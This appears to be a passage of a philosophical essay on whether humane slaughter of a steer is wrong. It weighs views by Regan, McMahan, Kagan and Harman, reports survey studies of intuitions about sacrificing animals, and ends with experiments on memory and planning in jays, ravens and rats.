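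Regan explained his answer in a letter to The New York Review of Books in 1985, after Singer had reviewed the book there. He argued that nobody has a right to have their lesser harm count for more than somebody else's greater harm, and that death would be a lesser harm for the dog because humans, he thinks, have more sources of satisfaction to lose, including the satisfaction of thinking impartially about moral choices. He compares harms between individuals without adding them up, so he accepts that it would not be wrong to throw out a million dogs to save the four humans. He would also throw out a million humans to save one dog, if death would harm each of them less than it would harm the dog.

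So the size of the loss determines who should be sacrificed in the lifeboat, though it makes no difference to whether killing an animal on the farm is wrong. In our example, the man loses 1,200 units by dying and a steer loses 180. Seven steers together lose 1,260, more than the man, but Regan would sacrifice any number of steers to save him.

In the book he does count numbers when the harms are comparable. Otherwise he would have to drown a million 40-year-olds to save one 39-year-old, who has slightly more to lose. But if two losses are just similar enough to be comparable, two deaths with the smaller loss are worse than one with the larger, whereas if the losses are slightly less similar, even a million deaths with the smaller loss are not. It is hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much.

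Edwards argues in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth* that Regan abandons his own principles in his treatment of the lifeboat dog, that he is right to do so, and that he should give up the claim that all subjects-of-a-life have equal worth. DeGrazia (1991) similarly argues that if there are no differences in moral status, we have no more reason to save a human than a trout when both are in a lifeboat.

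Regan can resist both conclusions. He distinguishes the value of an individual from the value of its life, which depends on how much it loses by dying. A doctor who gives the only dose of a drug to a 20-year-old instead of an 85-year-old needn't think the older patient matters less. The trout may likewise have less to lose than the human, even if they have equal status.

Singer's objection in the same exchange is more damaging. Regan had said that laboratory animals differ from the dog in the boat because scientists force them to run a risk they would not otherwise run. Singer imagines a new virus that is killing both dogs and humans. Scientists can find a cure only by doing fatal experiments on some of those already infected. Nobody has forced the sick dogs into danger, so if we may throw a dog out of the boat, it seems we may experiment on a sick one. And if numbers don't count, we may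 experiment on a million dogs to avoid experimenting on one human, which a utilitarian would not allow. Singer also cites the philosopher Dale Jamieson's point that we don't ask whether people fell into the water or were pushed before we pull them out.

Regan could have answered better by pointing out that the scientists need a dog to infect, while the people in the boat have no use for the dog and would be just as safe if it had never come aboard. Someone who objects to treating animals as resources can therefore forbid the experiment and still allow the dog to be thrown overboard, however the victims came to be in danger. But the same objection also rules out infecting one dying dog to save a thousand others.

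None of these answers helps the farmer's case, because the steer has grass, good health and a neighbour willing to take it, and nobody's life depends on its death. Francione makes the general point with the example of a burning house. Most of us would save a child before either a dog or an elderly stranger, but we don't infer that we may experiment on elderly strangers.

### One chimpanzee or one child

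McMahan's best argument against animal rights is his case of a chimpanzee whose organs could save two five-year-olds. Unlike the dog in the lifeboat, the chimpanzee is in no danger, but McMahan thinks most people would let surgeons kill it, including most people who are vegetarians for moral reasons. Virtually nobody would let surgeons kill one child to save two others. He infers that animals lack the rights that protect persons, so in 2008 he judged humane farming only by comparing interests.

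Regan has to reject the intuition about the chimpanzee, because the surgeons would be treating it as a resource. This is more reasonable than it sounds, since McMahan himself says that self-interest and irrational religious belief have distorted our intuitions about the moral status of animals and made them almost entirely unreliable. He trusts this one because people who have given up meat share it, and because he thinks that differences between chimpanzees and children support it. But vegetarians may still be biased in favor of children, since they are human and may have children themselves.

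One can also accept the intuition but deny what McMahan infers from it. Perhaps the chimpanzee has a right not to be killed, but one weak enough for two children's lives to outweigh it. The pleasure of eating beef might still be far too little to outweigh a steer's right.

In 2008 McMahan rejected the view that animals have a weaker right not to be killed than humans do. He said that a right of a given type is generally thought to be equally strong in everyone who has it. If its strength varied with the interest it protects, talk of rights would add hardly anything to talk of interests. And if all humans had the stronger right and all animals the weaker one, whatever their minds were like, species itself would have to matter morally, which he denies.

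The middle point matters most, and there is a good reply to it. The strength of a right could depend on the victim's moral status rather than on its interest in living. Such a right would also rule out some killings that respect for interests allows. For example, if only the strength of interests counts, surgeons may kill one chimpanzee to save another that has slightly more to live for, but they may not if the first chimpanzee has even a weak right not to be killed.

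We can't tell from the original case which of these views people hold, because replacing the child on the operating table with a chimpanzee changes both the victim's species and the victim's status relative to the patients. To find out whether people think animals have any right of this kind, we need cases where the victims and the beneficiaries belong to the same species.

### Killing ten to save a hundred

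Several philosophers have guessed what people would say. Robert Nozick suggested in 1974, without endorsing it, that we might accept "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five. Shelly Kagan expected most people to feel the same about rabbits, as Kahane and Caviola report in *Are the Folk Utilitarian about Animals?*

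Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, tested this in ten studies with 4,662 participants. One study recruited 918 Americans online and kept the 905 who passed attention checks. Each participant read about a rare virus that would kill 100 individuals. The only way to save them was to develop a vaccine by infecting ten healthy individuals of the same species, who would die. Each group of participants read about either humans or one of five kinds of animal. Participants rated the act from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), with 4 as neutral. They also gave the smallest number of lives saved that would justify killing the ten, or said that no number would.

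| Species | Average rating | Said it was never right | Lives saved that would justify killing ten (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% | 45 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

Participants were much more willing to sacrifice animals than humans, but most of them weren't utilitarians about animals. Someone who wanted only to save as many lives as possible would kill ten pigs to save eleven. A quarter of the participants who read about pigs would never have killed the ten, and those who gave a number required a median of 50 pigs to be saved. Some of this caution may come from doubt about whether the vaccine would work, but Caviola and colleagues conclude that people apply constraints to animals as well as to humans, and that the constraints are weaker when people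 value the victim less.

In a further study people judged four killings described in a sentence each, and said whether it was right to kill ten individuals to save a hundred:

| | Said it was right | Said it was never right, whatever the number saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ten humans to save humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Ten humans to save pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Ten pigs to save pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| Ten pigs to save humans | 83.8% | 14.8% |

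It made little difference whether the pigs died for other pigs or for humans. This suggests that people would let surgeons kill McMahan's chimpanzee mainly because the victim is an animal, not because the patients are children.

The researchers also tested whether people simply care more about good results when animals are involved. In a study of 124 people, they used a statistical method that separates reluctance to harm the few from the wish to help the many. Participants were much less reluctant to harm animals than humans, but their wish to help was about equally strong for both.

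Another 208 participants, students at Oxford, believed that researchers were really planning painful experiments on 50 infants or 50 young pigs to help thousands of the same species. They could give part of their £3 payment to a campaign against the project. They gave an average of 52 pence when the subjects were infants and 21 pence when they were pigs. The experiments would do no lasting damage, so this result is about pain, not killing.

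These answers may reflect more than beliefs about rights. In another study, the researchers divided 603 people into three groups and asked one group about destroying ten objects, such as paintings or chairs, to save a hundred. That group's average rating was 5.83 rather than 7, though nobody thinks that a chair has a right. A rating below 7 may therefore express a general dislike of destroying things, and only part of the reluctance to kill pigs may come from a sense that the pigs have a claim.

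The results also offer little support for the idea that rights grow stronger as minds grow more complex. Chimpanzees scored no better than dogs or pandas, and more people refused ever to kill squirrels than refused ever to kill chimpanzees. The only clear differences among the animals were that people were more willing to sacrifice pigs than dogs or pandas. People also still favoured humans over animals that the researchers described as more intelligent and more able to suffer than those humans. Someone who thinks our intuition about McMahan's chimpanzee is a prejudice could fairly cite this as evidence.

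### Rights of different strengths

Kagan set out a graded view in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). Ouyang explains in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (2024) that, for Kagan, a being counts morally if it can feel pleasure or pain, or if it has preferences about how its life goes. How much it counts depends on how developed its psychological capacities are. Kagan does not himself believe in constraints, but he says that those who do should extend them to animals. According to Kahane and Caviola, Kagan describes a scale of rights in which stronger rights take more good to outweigh.

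By 2021 McMahan had come to a similar position, that animals with moral status are protected by constraints, which he is willing to call rights. The greater an animal's psychological capacities, the stronger these constraints are. Adult mammals have memories, beliefs and desires, so they have moral status and aren't simply replaceable. The constraint against killing an animal of low status would rule out killing it to save another whose interest in living is only slightly stronger. It might allow the killing if that would save two such animals, one with a much stronger interest, or one of higher status whose interest is no stronger.

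McMahan supports this with a case in which a woman of 20 will die within hours unless surgeons find her an organ. They could take it from a young pig that would otherwise live ten more years, or they could secretly kill a dying man and take his. The man has a few days left, has no friends, family or unfinished projects, and has refused to be a donor. The pig would lose more than the man, even if its loss is discounted because it has weak ties to its future, and the man's organ is slightly more likely to work. McMahan still thinks the surgeons should kill the pig.

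Killing one individual can be worse than killing another even when the first has a much weaker interest in living on. With the weights from the earlier section, ten more years are worth 10 units to a steer, while one more week is worth less than half a unit to the adult. Yet McMahan suspects that most people would think it worse to kill a person with a week to live than a cow with ten contented years ahead. Unequal harm explains the lifeboat case, but it can't explain this judgment. The dying man's refusal may explain part of it, since the pig can't refuse, but most of us would be just as shocked if the surgeons had killed him without asking.

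Suppose the farmer may kill the steer only if the benefits are at least five times the steer's loss. This figure is invented, though it matches the median answer of 50 pigs saved for ten killed. On the deprivation view, the steer loses 180 units, so the benefits must be at least 900 units. A thousand meals that each gave 0.2 units of extra pleasure would provide 200. New cattle could provide 900 only if killing this steer made room for 45 more that each lived to the age of two.

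The constraint matters most when the competing interests are close in size. On one set of assumptions we considered earlier, the diners' interest was 3 units and the steer's was 2.7, so comparing interests narrowly favoured the diners. With the constraint, the diners' interest would have to be 13.5 units. A right far weaker than a person's is therefore enough to make most humane beef production wrong, and the surgeons' case doesn't show that cattle lack such a right.

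### Who ranks where

Kagan's main argument for ranking beings by status is about how to distribute benefits. Most animals are much worse off than most humans. If animals had the same status as humans, and we ought to reduce inequality, we would have to spend most of our resources on animals. Kagan thinks this is absurd, and says other plausible principles of distribution lead to the same result.

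Ouyang replies that the powerful have always found such demands absurd. An ancient Chinese emperor would have thought it outlandish to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. Humans have even more power over animals, and animals can't petition or rebel to correct our view of them. This weakens Kagan's argument but doesn't show that he is wrong, since a demand that the powerful call excessive may really be excessive. In any case, the argument is about how much we must do for animals. Someone could think we owe wild rabbits no help and still hold that we may not kill a steer for its beef.

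The ranking also seems to imply that some ordinary adult humans count for slightly less than others, since people differ in memory and other capacities on which it bases status. Kagan answers that the differences are too small to matter in practice, and that moral rules have to suit beings with our limited knowledge and motives. But he admits that most people reject even tiny differences of status between ordinary adults. McMahan calls the problem a challenge for anyone who thinks it worse to kill a person than an animal and doesn't think that species alone explains why.

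One solution is to let status rise with mental capacity and level off once a being is a person, a possibility that *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) attributes to DeGrazia. Without such a ceiling, there could be beings that rank above us, which a later section considers. *Moral Status* also divides beings into groups, giving moral status to all sentient beings but rights to only some of them. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses the standard objection to cut-offs, that an individual just below the line hardly differs from one just above it. McMahan adds that each of us grew from a fetus into an adult without passing from low to full status in a single week. Regan faces the objection too, because memory and anticipation come in degrees but inherent value, as he describes it, does not.

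Humans with severe cognitive disabilities are a harder case for the graded view than forgetful adults. Suppose the dying patient in McMahan's hospital has never had a mind more developed than the pig's. If only actual capacities count, this patient has no higher status than the pig and much less to lose, so the surgeons should kill the patient and spare the pig, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

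Kagan can avoid it in some cases, because he also counts capacities that a being will develop or could have had by now. This raises the status of the newborn in our example and of a man whose brain was injured in a car crash. It less clearly helps someone whose genes ruled out those capacities from the start, and McMahan doubts that potential can raise status at all. Those who give every sentient being equal status can protect this patient without counting such capacities, but they must also protect the pig and let the woman of 20 die.

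## Whether an animal's pain can matter and its death not

Most people who buy humane beef don't think in terms of rights. They think we have strong reasons not to hurt a steer and weak reasons, or none, not to kill it. Harman argues that anyone who accepts the first half of this belief should give up the second. Her argument begins by asking why it is wrong to hurt a steer at all:

1. Part of the explanation is that steers have moral status.
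2. The rest is that significantly harming anything with moral status is wrong unless something justifies it.
3. Painlessly killing a healthy animal in the prime of life harms it significantly.
4. So killing a healthy steer painlessly is also wrong unless something justifies it.

Suppose a man deafens a dog under anaesthetic for a joke, and the dog lives contentedly without its hearing. It never feels any pain, yet most of us would say that the man wronged it. This is a reason to doubt the objection that step 2 is broader than it needs to be because the only thing we must not do to animals is cause them pain.

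Harman defends step 3 by comparing painless killing to deafening someone. Both only keep good things from the victim, yet deafening someone certainly harms them. Keeping good things from someone often needs no excuse, as when a friend decides not to give you £1,000. Harman thinks deafening is different because it physically interferes with the victim, as killing an animal does.

She also rejects the idea that death is bad only because it frustrates desires. One of her examples is a woman who enjoys life but has no expectations, desires or plans for the future. Death would still be bad for this woman, and if she has always been like that, Belshaw can't reply that she used to want a future.

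### An operation on a cat

A stranger defence of humane slaughter holds that an animal is a series of short-lived stages, and that only the stages have moral status, not the whole animal. On this view, pain matters because some stage feels it, while a painless killing hurts no stage and only prevents later ones from existing. Bradley mentions a similar idea in a note, that perhaps no cow lasts more than an instant and a new individual takes its place at each moment.

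Harman agrees that a thing can lack moral status even when all its parts have it. Suppose Bill wants to injure you badly to prevent a worse injury to Gertrude, who will live a hundred years from now. He can't excuse this by saying that the combination of you and Gertrude will be better off, because the combination has no moral status, even though you do.

Her objection is about a young cat that needs serious surgery. The operation will cause it quite a lot of pain for a few days and serious discomfort for a month, but then it will have a long, happy life. Without the operation it will die within days, with little discomfort. Surely the vet may operate. But if only stages mattered, he would be doing something like what Bill does, hurting one being for the sake of others. Operating would be even harder to justify, because these others will exist only if he operates, so they lose nothing if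 he doesn't.

The obvious justification for painful surgery on a cat is that the cat that suffers also gets the long life. If so, the cat's future life counts when we decide whether to operate, and it is hard to see why it should stop counting when somebody wants to kill the cat. This is awkward for defenders of humane slaughter, many of whom have paid a vet to perform a painful procedure on a pet.

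### The steer at the vet

Suppose the two-year-old steer falls ill and will die painlessly in its sleep within days. A free operation would cure it but cause 5 units of pain, which is as bad for the steer as six months of its ordinary life are good. The steer would then live its eighteen good years, worth 180 units.

| View | Should the vet operate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Epicurean view | No | The pain is bad for the steer, and death is not |
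| Belshaw | No | Later pleasures can't compensate an animal for pain |
| Velleman | No reason to | The good moments don't add up to anything that could justify the pain |
| Deprivation view | Yes | 180 − 5 = 175 |
| McMahan's discount | Yes | 18 − 5 = 13 |
| Total view, if no other animal would take its place | Yes | 180 − 5 = 175 |
| Total view, if nine healthy steers would take its place | No | They would have 180 units without the pain |
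| Animal rights | Yes | The operation is for the steer's own good |

The vet is hardest to defend on the views that make the farmer easiest to defend. If 180 units of later good are worth 5 units of pain to the steer, then losing that good harms it more than the pain would. Someone who thinks causing that much pain needs a serious justification should therefore think the killing needs one at least as serious.

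Belshaw avoids this by denying that the operation is good for the steer, since he thinks that only people can accept pain for the sake of something better. In his view, a fox that gnaws off its leg to escape a trap is driven by its present pain and fear, not by a calculation that freedom will be worth the extra pain. He is probably right about the fox. But a two-year-old child with appendicitis can't weigh the pain of an operation against the rest of her life either, so her parents and surgeons choose for her. We don't conclude that the rest of her life can't make up for the pain.

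### Pleasures and pains that are far away

McMahan's discount passes the test in the table partly because the steer's good years begin soon after the operation. He describes a harder case, called Suffering Now, in which saving an animal's life will cause it moderate suffering for a few days. The animal will then feel neither good nor bad for five years and be very happy for the next ten.

Suppose our steer needed a similar operation, which would cause 5 units of pain now, followed by five neutral years and then thirteen good ones worth 130 units in total. The weights from the earlier section, which start at 0.6 and fall by a third each year, reduce the 130 units to about 2.4, which is less than the pain. The steer's present interests therefore favour letting it die, even though the operation would make its life as a whole 125 units better.

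If weak ties shrink an animal's future pleasures, they should shrink its future pains too. Harman builds her objection to the discount on this, using two sick animals:

- Billy is a cow whose illness will soon cause mild suffering, then months of agony, then death. Surgery will make him suffer more over the next two weeks than the illness would, but it will cure him.
- Tommy is a horse who will feel fine for five years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. Surgery now will make him suffer for two weeks, though much less severely, and give him another fifteen healthy years.

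She thinks both operations are permissible because each is in the animal's interests overall. The discount can explain why we may operate on Billy, because his agony is close. But she assumes a horse has almost no psychological ties to itself five years in the future. If so, Tommy has a strong interest in avoiding the pain of surgery and almost none in avoiding the later agony or in living beyond it.

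We can reach the same result without assuming that his ties disappear. Suppose Tommy gets 10 units of good from each year of life, and would suffer 5 units of pain from the surgery or 30 from the later illness. With the falling weights, his present interest in avoiding the illness's pain is worth 2.4 units, and his interest in the ten extra years is worth 2.3. These total 4.7, slightly less than the 5 units of pain from surgery, even though surgery would make his life as a whole 125 units better.

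McMahan replies that the discount applies to a horse's present interests, but its future interests also count. Tommy will still be alive in five years whether or not the vet operates, and he will then have a strong interest in avoiding the agony. An owner who cares about him as much then as now should count that interest in full, and so should choose the operation.

This is a good answer to the case as Harman wrote it. But McMahan notes that Harman could add a third option, killing the horse. Whether Tommy has any interests in five years' time then depends on the owner's choice. Owners of sick horses usually have this option. Suppose Tommy's owner plans to give him five good years and put him down painlessly the day before the illness begins to hurt. The operation's only benefit to Tommy is then ten more years of life, which are worth 100 units on the deprivation view and 2.3 after the discount.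 So McMahan's reply explains why Tommy's distant pain matters, but his distant years still hardly matter after the discount, and a steer loses future years when a farmer kills it.

### Counting future pain in full

McMahan admits that another case, Suffering Later, is a counterexample to the discount taken on its own. In this case, we can save an animal's life, but it will then have only a few days of moderate happiness and five neutral years before it suffers intensely for a few weeks and dies. If we save it, nobody will be able to prevent the suffering. Suppose the happiness is worth 3 units and the suffering 30. The discount reduces the suffering to 2.4, so it seems that we should save the animal for the sake of a few pleasant days, which hardly anyone would accept.

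McMahan's solution is to discount future pleasures but not future pains, a view he calls the Asymmetric Interest Account in *Early Death and Later Suffering*. On this view, how strongly we should want to prevent a pain depends on how bad it will be when it comes, even if the animal has no ties to its future self. He thinks most people already make this distinction between pleasure and pain when they consider having children.

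The new danger is that discounting future pleasure but not future pain seems to require us to kill many animals with good lives for their own sake. Suppose each of the steer's future years contains 12 units of pleasure and 2 of pain, which leaves the usual 10. Over eighteen years, that comes to 216 units of pleasure and 36 of pain. If we multiply the pleasure by 0.1 and count the pain in full, we get 21.6 against 36, so the pain outweighs the pleasure.

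McMahan avoids this by separating two things a future pleasure can do. It can give us a reason to keep an animal alive, which he calls reason-giving weight, or it can make up for the animal's pain, which he calls offsetting weight. The steer's good days come before and after its bad ones, and its ties to both are equally weak. So each year's pleasure first makes up for that year's pain, and only the 10 units left over each year are discounted. The total is 18 units in favour of keeping the steer alive.

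The problem remains when the pain comes long before the pleasure, as in Suffering Now. For an animal with some ties to its future, McMahan thinks it may be better to let it die, because distant happiness may not make up for pain that is about to start. He concedes that this seems implausible, though not highly implausible, and adds that people who think suffering is worse for animals than death should welcome the conclusion. But they might still object to letting a puppy die because its happy years will come after a painful month and a long, dull convalescence.

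### What twenty meals can justify

In the same chapter, McMahan argues that people who eat only humane meat are committed to a much more surprising comparison than they realise. He supposes that one animal provides twenty meals, each giving somebody 10 units more pleasure than a meal of plants would. (These units are unrelated to the steer's.) Humane meat-eaters think this extra pleasure is enough to justify killing an animal with many good years ahead.

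McMahan thinks we may cause a person at most a tiny amount of suffering to give twenty others the same pleasure. If an animal's suffering counts for a tenth as much as a person's, we may cause the animal ten times that amount, which is still small. So causing the animal slightly more suffering than that is worse than taking away years of good life, even though losing those years would be far worse for the animal than the suffering. He calls this claim "Suffering Is Worse".

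The argument relies on more than weighing pleasure against pain. The diners gain 200 units of pleasure in total, so someone who only added everything up would allow almost 200 units of suffering for the person, and almost 2,000 for the animal if its suffering counts for a tenth as much. We allow only a tiny amount of suffering for the person because we accept a constraint against hurting one person to please others, or because we think suffering matters much more than pleasure. McMahan assumes that whatever protects the person also protects the animal, but only a tenth as strongly.

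A humane meat-eater could reject this assumption and say that we may hurt animals whenever people gain enough from it. Their attitudes to pain and death would then not conflict. Harman accepts that this position is possible, but it makes our reasons against hurting animals weak, and very different from our reasons against hurting people. It also weakens the objection to factory farming, because factory farming gives a great many people cheap meat.

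Perhaps an animal's lower moral status makes it less wrong to kill it but no less wrong to hurt it. McMahan is drawn to this view in *Suffering and Moral Status*, where he recalls the pain of his kidney stones. Suppose a stranger could relieve either him or a dog in equal agony, and tossed a coin to decide. He could complain that the pain disrupted his activities more than the dog's, or that people should favour one another. But he doubts he could honestly say that his higher status meant the stranger should have helped him.

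McMahan can't find a good reason for treating pain and death differently. Suffering is bad in itself, while death is bad mainly because it prevents good things. It would be odd if moral status gave us extra reason not to deprive someone of good things, but no extra reason not to make them suffer. McMahan is inclined to think that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's, though not much less, and he is uncomfortable with this conclusion.

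But even if we could justify the different treatment, it wouldn't be enough for the humane meat-eater. It would show that killing a steer is much less wrong than killing a man, while hurting a steer is nearly as wrong as hurting a man. Killing a steer could still be at least as wrong as hurting it slightly.

### Giving suffering priority

A simpler defence is that suffering matters more than happiness, whoever feels it. Some philosophers think we may never hurt a person without her consent just to give her a benefit, although we may do it to spare her something worse. McMahan objects that people willingly endure a lot of pain to get things they would not suffer without. Doctors also save unconscious patients who will be in pain when they wake. These patients would feel no pain if they died, so the doctors are causing pain to give them more life, and nobody thinks they should wait for consent.

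On a milder version, a unit of pain counts for several units of happiness. If it counts for ten, the steer's operation is as bad as losing 50 units of happiness, and the vet should still operate to secure 180. But the steer's death is then as bad for it as 18 units of pain, more than three times the pain of the operation. The death would be less bad than the operation only if pain counted more than 36 times as heavily as happiness, and then the vet should not operate. So no weighting justifies the operation while also making the killing a smaller harm than the pain. McMahan's discount doesn't help, since it only lowers the threshold from 36 to 3.6.

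One could go further and say that an animal's happiness doesn't matter at all, perhaps because pleasures like eating, playing and lying in the sun are too low to count. McMahan answers that small children have few other pleasures, so theirs would not matter either, except as preparation for better ones. Someone might reply that animals have a lower status, so these pleasures count for children but not for animals, but McMahan sees no reason to believe this.

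This view also gives us a reason to kill every animal before it next suffers. A contented dog will probably have a stomach ache eventually. If the ache counts and the dog's happiness doesn't, then a painless death today is best for the dog, and only its value to people, or the trouble of killing it, could justify letting it live. McMahan thinks this is plainly false.

Belshaw comes close to accepting it. He also doubts that most animals have much pleasure to lose. Kittens and lambs have fun for a short time, he says, but adult life is dreary. He doesn't conclude that we should get rid of wild animals, because their deaths would often be bad for other animals and for us. His position is consistent, but it makes the farmer's kindness to his cattle look rather pointless, since the kindest thing he could do for each calf would be to kill it before anything hurt it.

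A more moderate reply is that animals can suffer more intensely than they can enjoy themselves. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* supports this with its author's personal judgment that avoiding the pain of an average death in the wild would be worth giving up several years of life. The author infers that most animals probably experience more suffering than enjoyment, except perhaps those that live more than about three years.

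The first part of this may well be true. If someone could torture the steer badly enough to cause it 500 units of pain, that would be worse for it than losing 180 units by dying. But the deprivation view already implies this, and the comparison doesn't make the loss of 180 units small or show that slight pain is worse than death, which is what the humane meat-eater needs to show. If farm animals do have more suffering than happiness ahead of them, killing them painlessly is good for them. But then it was probably wrong to breed them, and the farmer can't defend himself by saying that they have good lives.

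### If the animal is going to live on

Someone might say instead that the vet may hurt the animal only because it will live to enjoy later pleasures. If a farmer kills a steer, the pleasures it would have had never exist, so no one is deprived of them.

This explains why we may vaccinate a calf that will live another year anyway. It less obviously explains the case of Harman's cat, which will live on only if the vet operates. But a defender of humane slaughter can borrow McMahan's distinction between the two kinds of weight. Parents are allowed to have a child who will sometimes be in pain, because the good things in its life will make up for the pain, but most people don't think those good things oblige the parents to have the child. Likewise, the cat's later happiness could make up for the pain of the operation without giving the vet any reason to operate.

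This is probably the best answer to the argument from veterinary treatment. Harman claims only that the operation is permissible, which is consistent with this reply. The reply also does not imply that we should kill every animal before it next suffers, because the animal's pleasures still make up for its pains.

But it implies that the cat's future happiness gives nobody a reason to save it. Suppose a single bitter pill would cure the cat and give it fifteen happy years, and a vet with the pill in his hand can't be bothered to give it. Most people would think that he had a strong reason to give the pill, for the cat's sake. If they are right, the happy years are a reason to keep the cat alive as well as an excuse for the bitter taste, and somebody who kills a healthy cat acts against the same reason.

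On one version of McMahan's view, future happiness gives us no reason to keep an animal alive if it has no psychological ties to its future. But he suspects that only much simpler animals lack such ties entirely. He thinks that most animals people could rear humanely for food have some, pigs more than cows and cows more than chickens, and that these ties give us some reason not to kill them. Whether a cattle farmer can use this defence therefore depends partly on what a steer remembers and expects.

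## What is known about animals' grasp of their own future

Steers cannot report what they remember or expect, so psychologists have to infer it from behaviour. How much their findings matter to the farmer depends on his view of death. On the deprivation view they hardly matter, because the steer loses eighteen good years whether or not it has any idea of them. They matter just as little on the Epicurean view and on hedonistic utilitarianism, which Singer now holds.

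Other views depend on facts about the animal's mind. Belshaw's view depends on whether a steer has categorical desires, and Singer's argument in *Practical Ethics* depends on whether it is aware of itself as having a past and a future. McMahan's discount depends on how strong the steer's ties to its future are. Those ties are stronger if it remembers its companions for two years than if it forgets them within a week.

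Much of the research is about episodic memory, which is memory of events one has lived through rather than facts one has learned. In people, it comes with an awareness that *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) describes as knowing that the self who had the past experience exists now and will exist later. This awareness is close to what Singer requires. Psychologists study episodic memory alongside planning because people use many of the same parts of the brain to remember past events and to imagine future ones.

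### Jays that remember what they hid

Scrub-jays, American relatives of the crow, hide food and dig it up later. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, used this habit to test their memory. The jays prefer wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts, but they had learned that the worms rot after a few days. Each bird hid one food in one half of a tray of sand and, five days later, hid the other food in the other half. Four hours after that, it could search the whole tray. A bird that remembered what it had hidden, where and when should look for the worms if it had hidden them second, because they would still be fresh, and for the peanuts if it had hidden the worms first. Before the test, the researchers removed all the food and changed the sand so that the birds couldn't see or smell what they had hidden.

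The experiment began with 23 jays, of which 17 hid enough of both foods to be included. In the main group of five, four searched the worm side first four hours after hiding the worms, and all five searched the peanut side first after 124 hours. The birds hadn't just forgotten the worms faster than the peanuts, because a second group went to the worm side first after both intervals. Birds in that group never saw a rotten worm, since the researchers always replaced the old ones with fresh ones.

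*Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) reports another experiment with the same result. But the jays may know what they hid, where and how long ago without recalling the occasion, which is why Clayton and Dickinson called the memory only "episodic-like". Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, illustrates the fact that such knowledge and memory can occur separately. He knows that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 but doesn't remember the signing, and he might vividly remember meeting someone but have no idea where or when.

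The test may also favour animals that depend on hiding food. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards* reports that chimpanzees failed a comparable task and searched by location instead. Few people would conclude from this that chimpanzees are less self-aware than jays.

Zentall prefers to test animals with an unexpected question. If someone asks what you ate last night, you probably have to think back to the meal, because you made no effort to memorise it. In one experiment, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they hadn't. Later, in the middle of a different task, the researchers showed them the two lights without warning. The pigeons chose correctly more than 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Their accuracy rose to over 80% when the researchers had surprised them by feeding them after a signal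 that usually meant no food, or by withholding food after a signal that usually meant a meal.

In a more impressive experiment, rats learned to smell a series of odours and pick out the one that came third from the end. The length of the series varied, so they couldn't know in advance which odour this would be. Then, while looking for food in a maze, they came across four new odours, and the researchers unexpectedly tested them on these. Every rat chose the third from the end. Zentall thinks the rats must have replayed what had happened to them. This is good evidence that rats can recall a recent episode, though it doesn't show that a rat thinks of itself as an animal with a past.

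### Breakfast, stones and bottle caps

*Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment by Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge. Eight jays went without food overnight and spent each morning shut in one of two rooms, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. After three mornings in each room, the jays received whole pine nuts and hid three times as many in the room without breakfast. Raby suspected that the jays might simply associate that room with hunger, so she ran a second test in which both rooms had breakfast, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays stored some of each food in the room that normally lacked it.

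The jay result is open to question. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the jays had not anticipated a future desire for a particular food, since they didn't prefer to store the food they would want more later. Jays may also have evolved a special skill for storing food, in which case the result would be little evidence of how they think about anything else.

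Ravens also hide food, but they don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) describes four experiments on five hand-raised ravens. Some birds learned to open a box of food with a stone, some learned to swap a token for food, and three learned both. The researchers then took away the box, or the person who traded, and offered the birds a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones.

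In 79% of trials on average, the ravens chose the stone and used it when the box came back fifteen minutes later. The researchers dropped one female from the later tool tests because she had worked out how to open the box without the stone. After a 17-hour delay, the remaining birds succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token.

The researchers also put a small treat on the tray. The ravens passed it up about 73% of the time to take an object that would get them better food fifteen minutes later. When they could use the object straight away, they passed up the treat every time. Kabadayi and Osvath take this difference as evidence that the birds considered how far off the reward was.

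### Learning to like bottle caps

The ravens may have managed all this without thinking about the future. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a learner that cannot imagine anything. It learns by association, which means that it comes to connect things that regularly follow one another. Each object or situation has a value, which moves a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever comes next:

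New value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what comes next − old value)

The token was a bottle cap. Suppose the food is worth 6 and the cap and the trader both start at 0. After the first swap, the trader is worth 1.2, because food followed his appearance. The cap is still worth nothing, because the trader was worth nothing when he appeared. After the second swap, the trader is worth 2.16 and the cap 0.24. With enough practice, both approach 6.

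Before the test, the real ravens practised swapping a cap for food 35 times. In Lind's simulation, that much practice would raise the cap's value to nearly 6, while he set the small treat's value at 2. The simulated raven therefore chooses the cap over the treat. This looks like self-control, but it results only from the value the cap gained through practice.

Lind's 500 simulated birds reproduced the main pattern of the ravens' results, including the perfect scores when the ravens could use the object at once, although the real birds did better with the stone. Kabadayi and Osvath had argued that habit couldn't explain the results because the ravens chose the right object the first time they faced the test. The simulated birds also tend to choose correctly the first time, because they practised before the test. Lind concludes that we can't rule out associative learning, which is weaker than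 saying that the ravens didn't plan.

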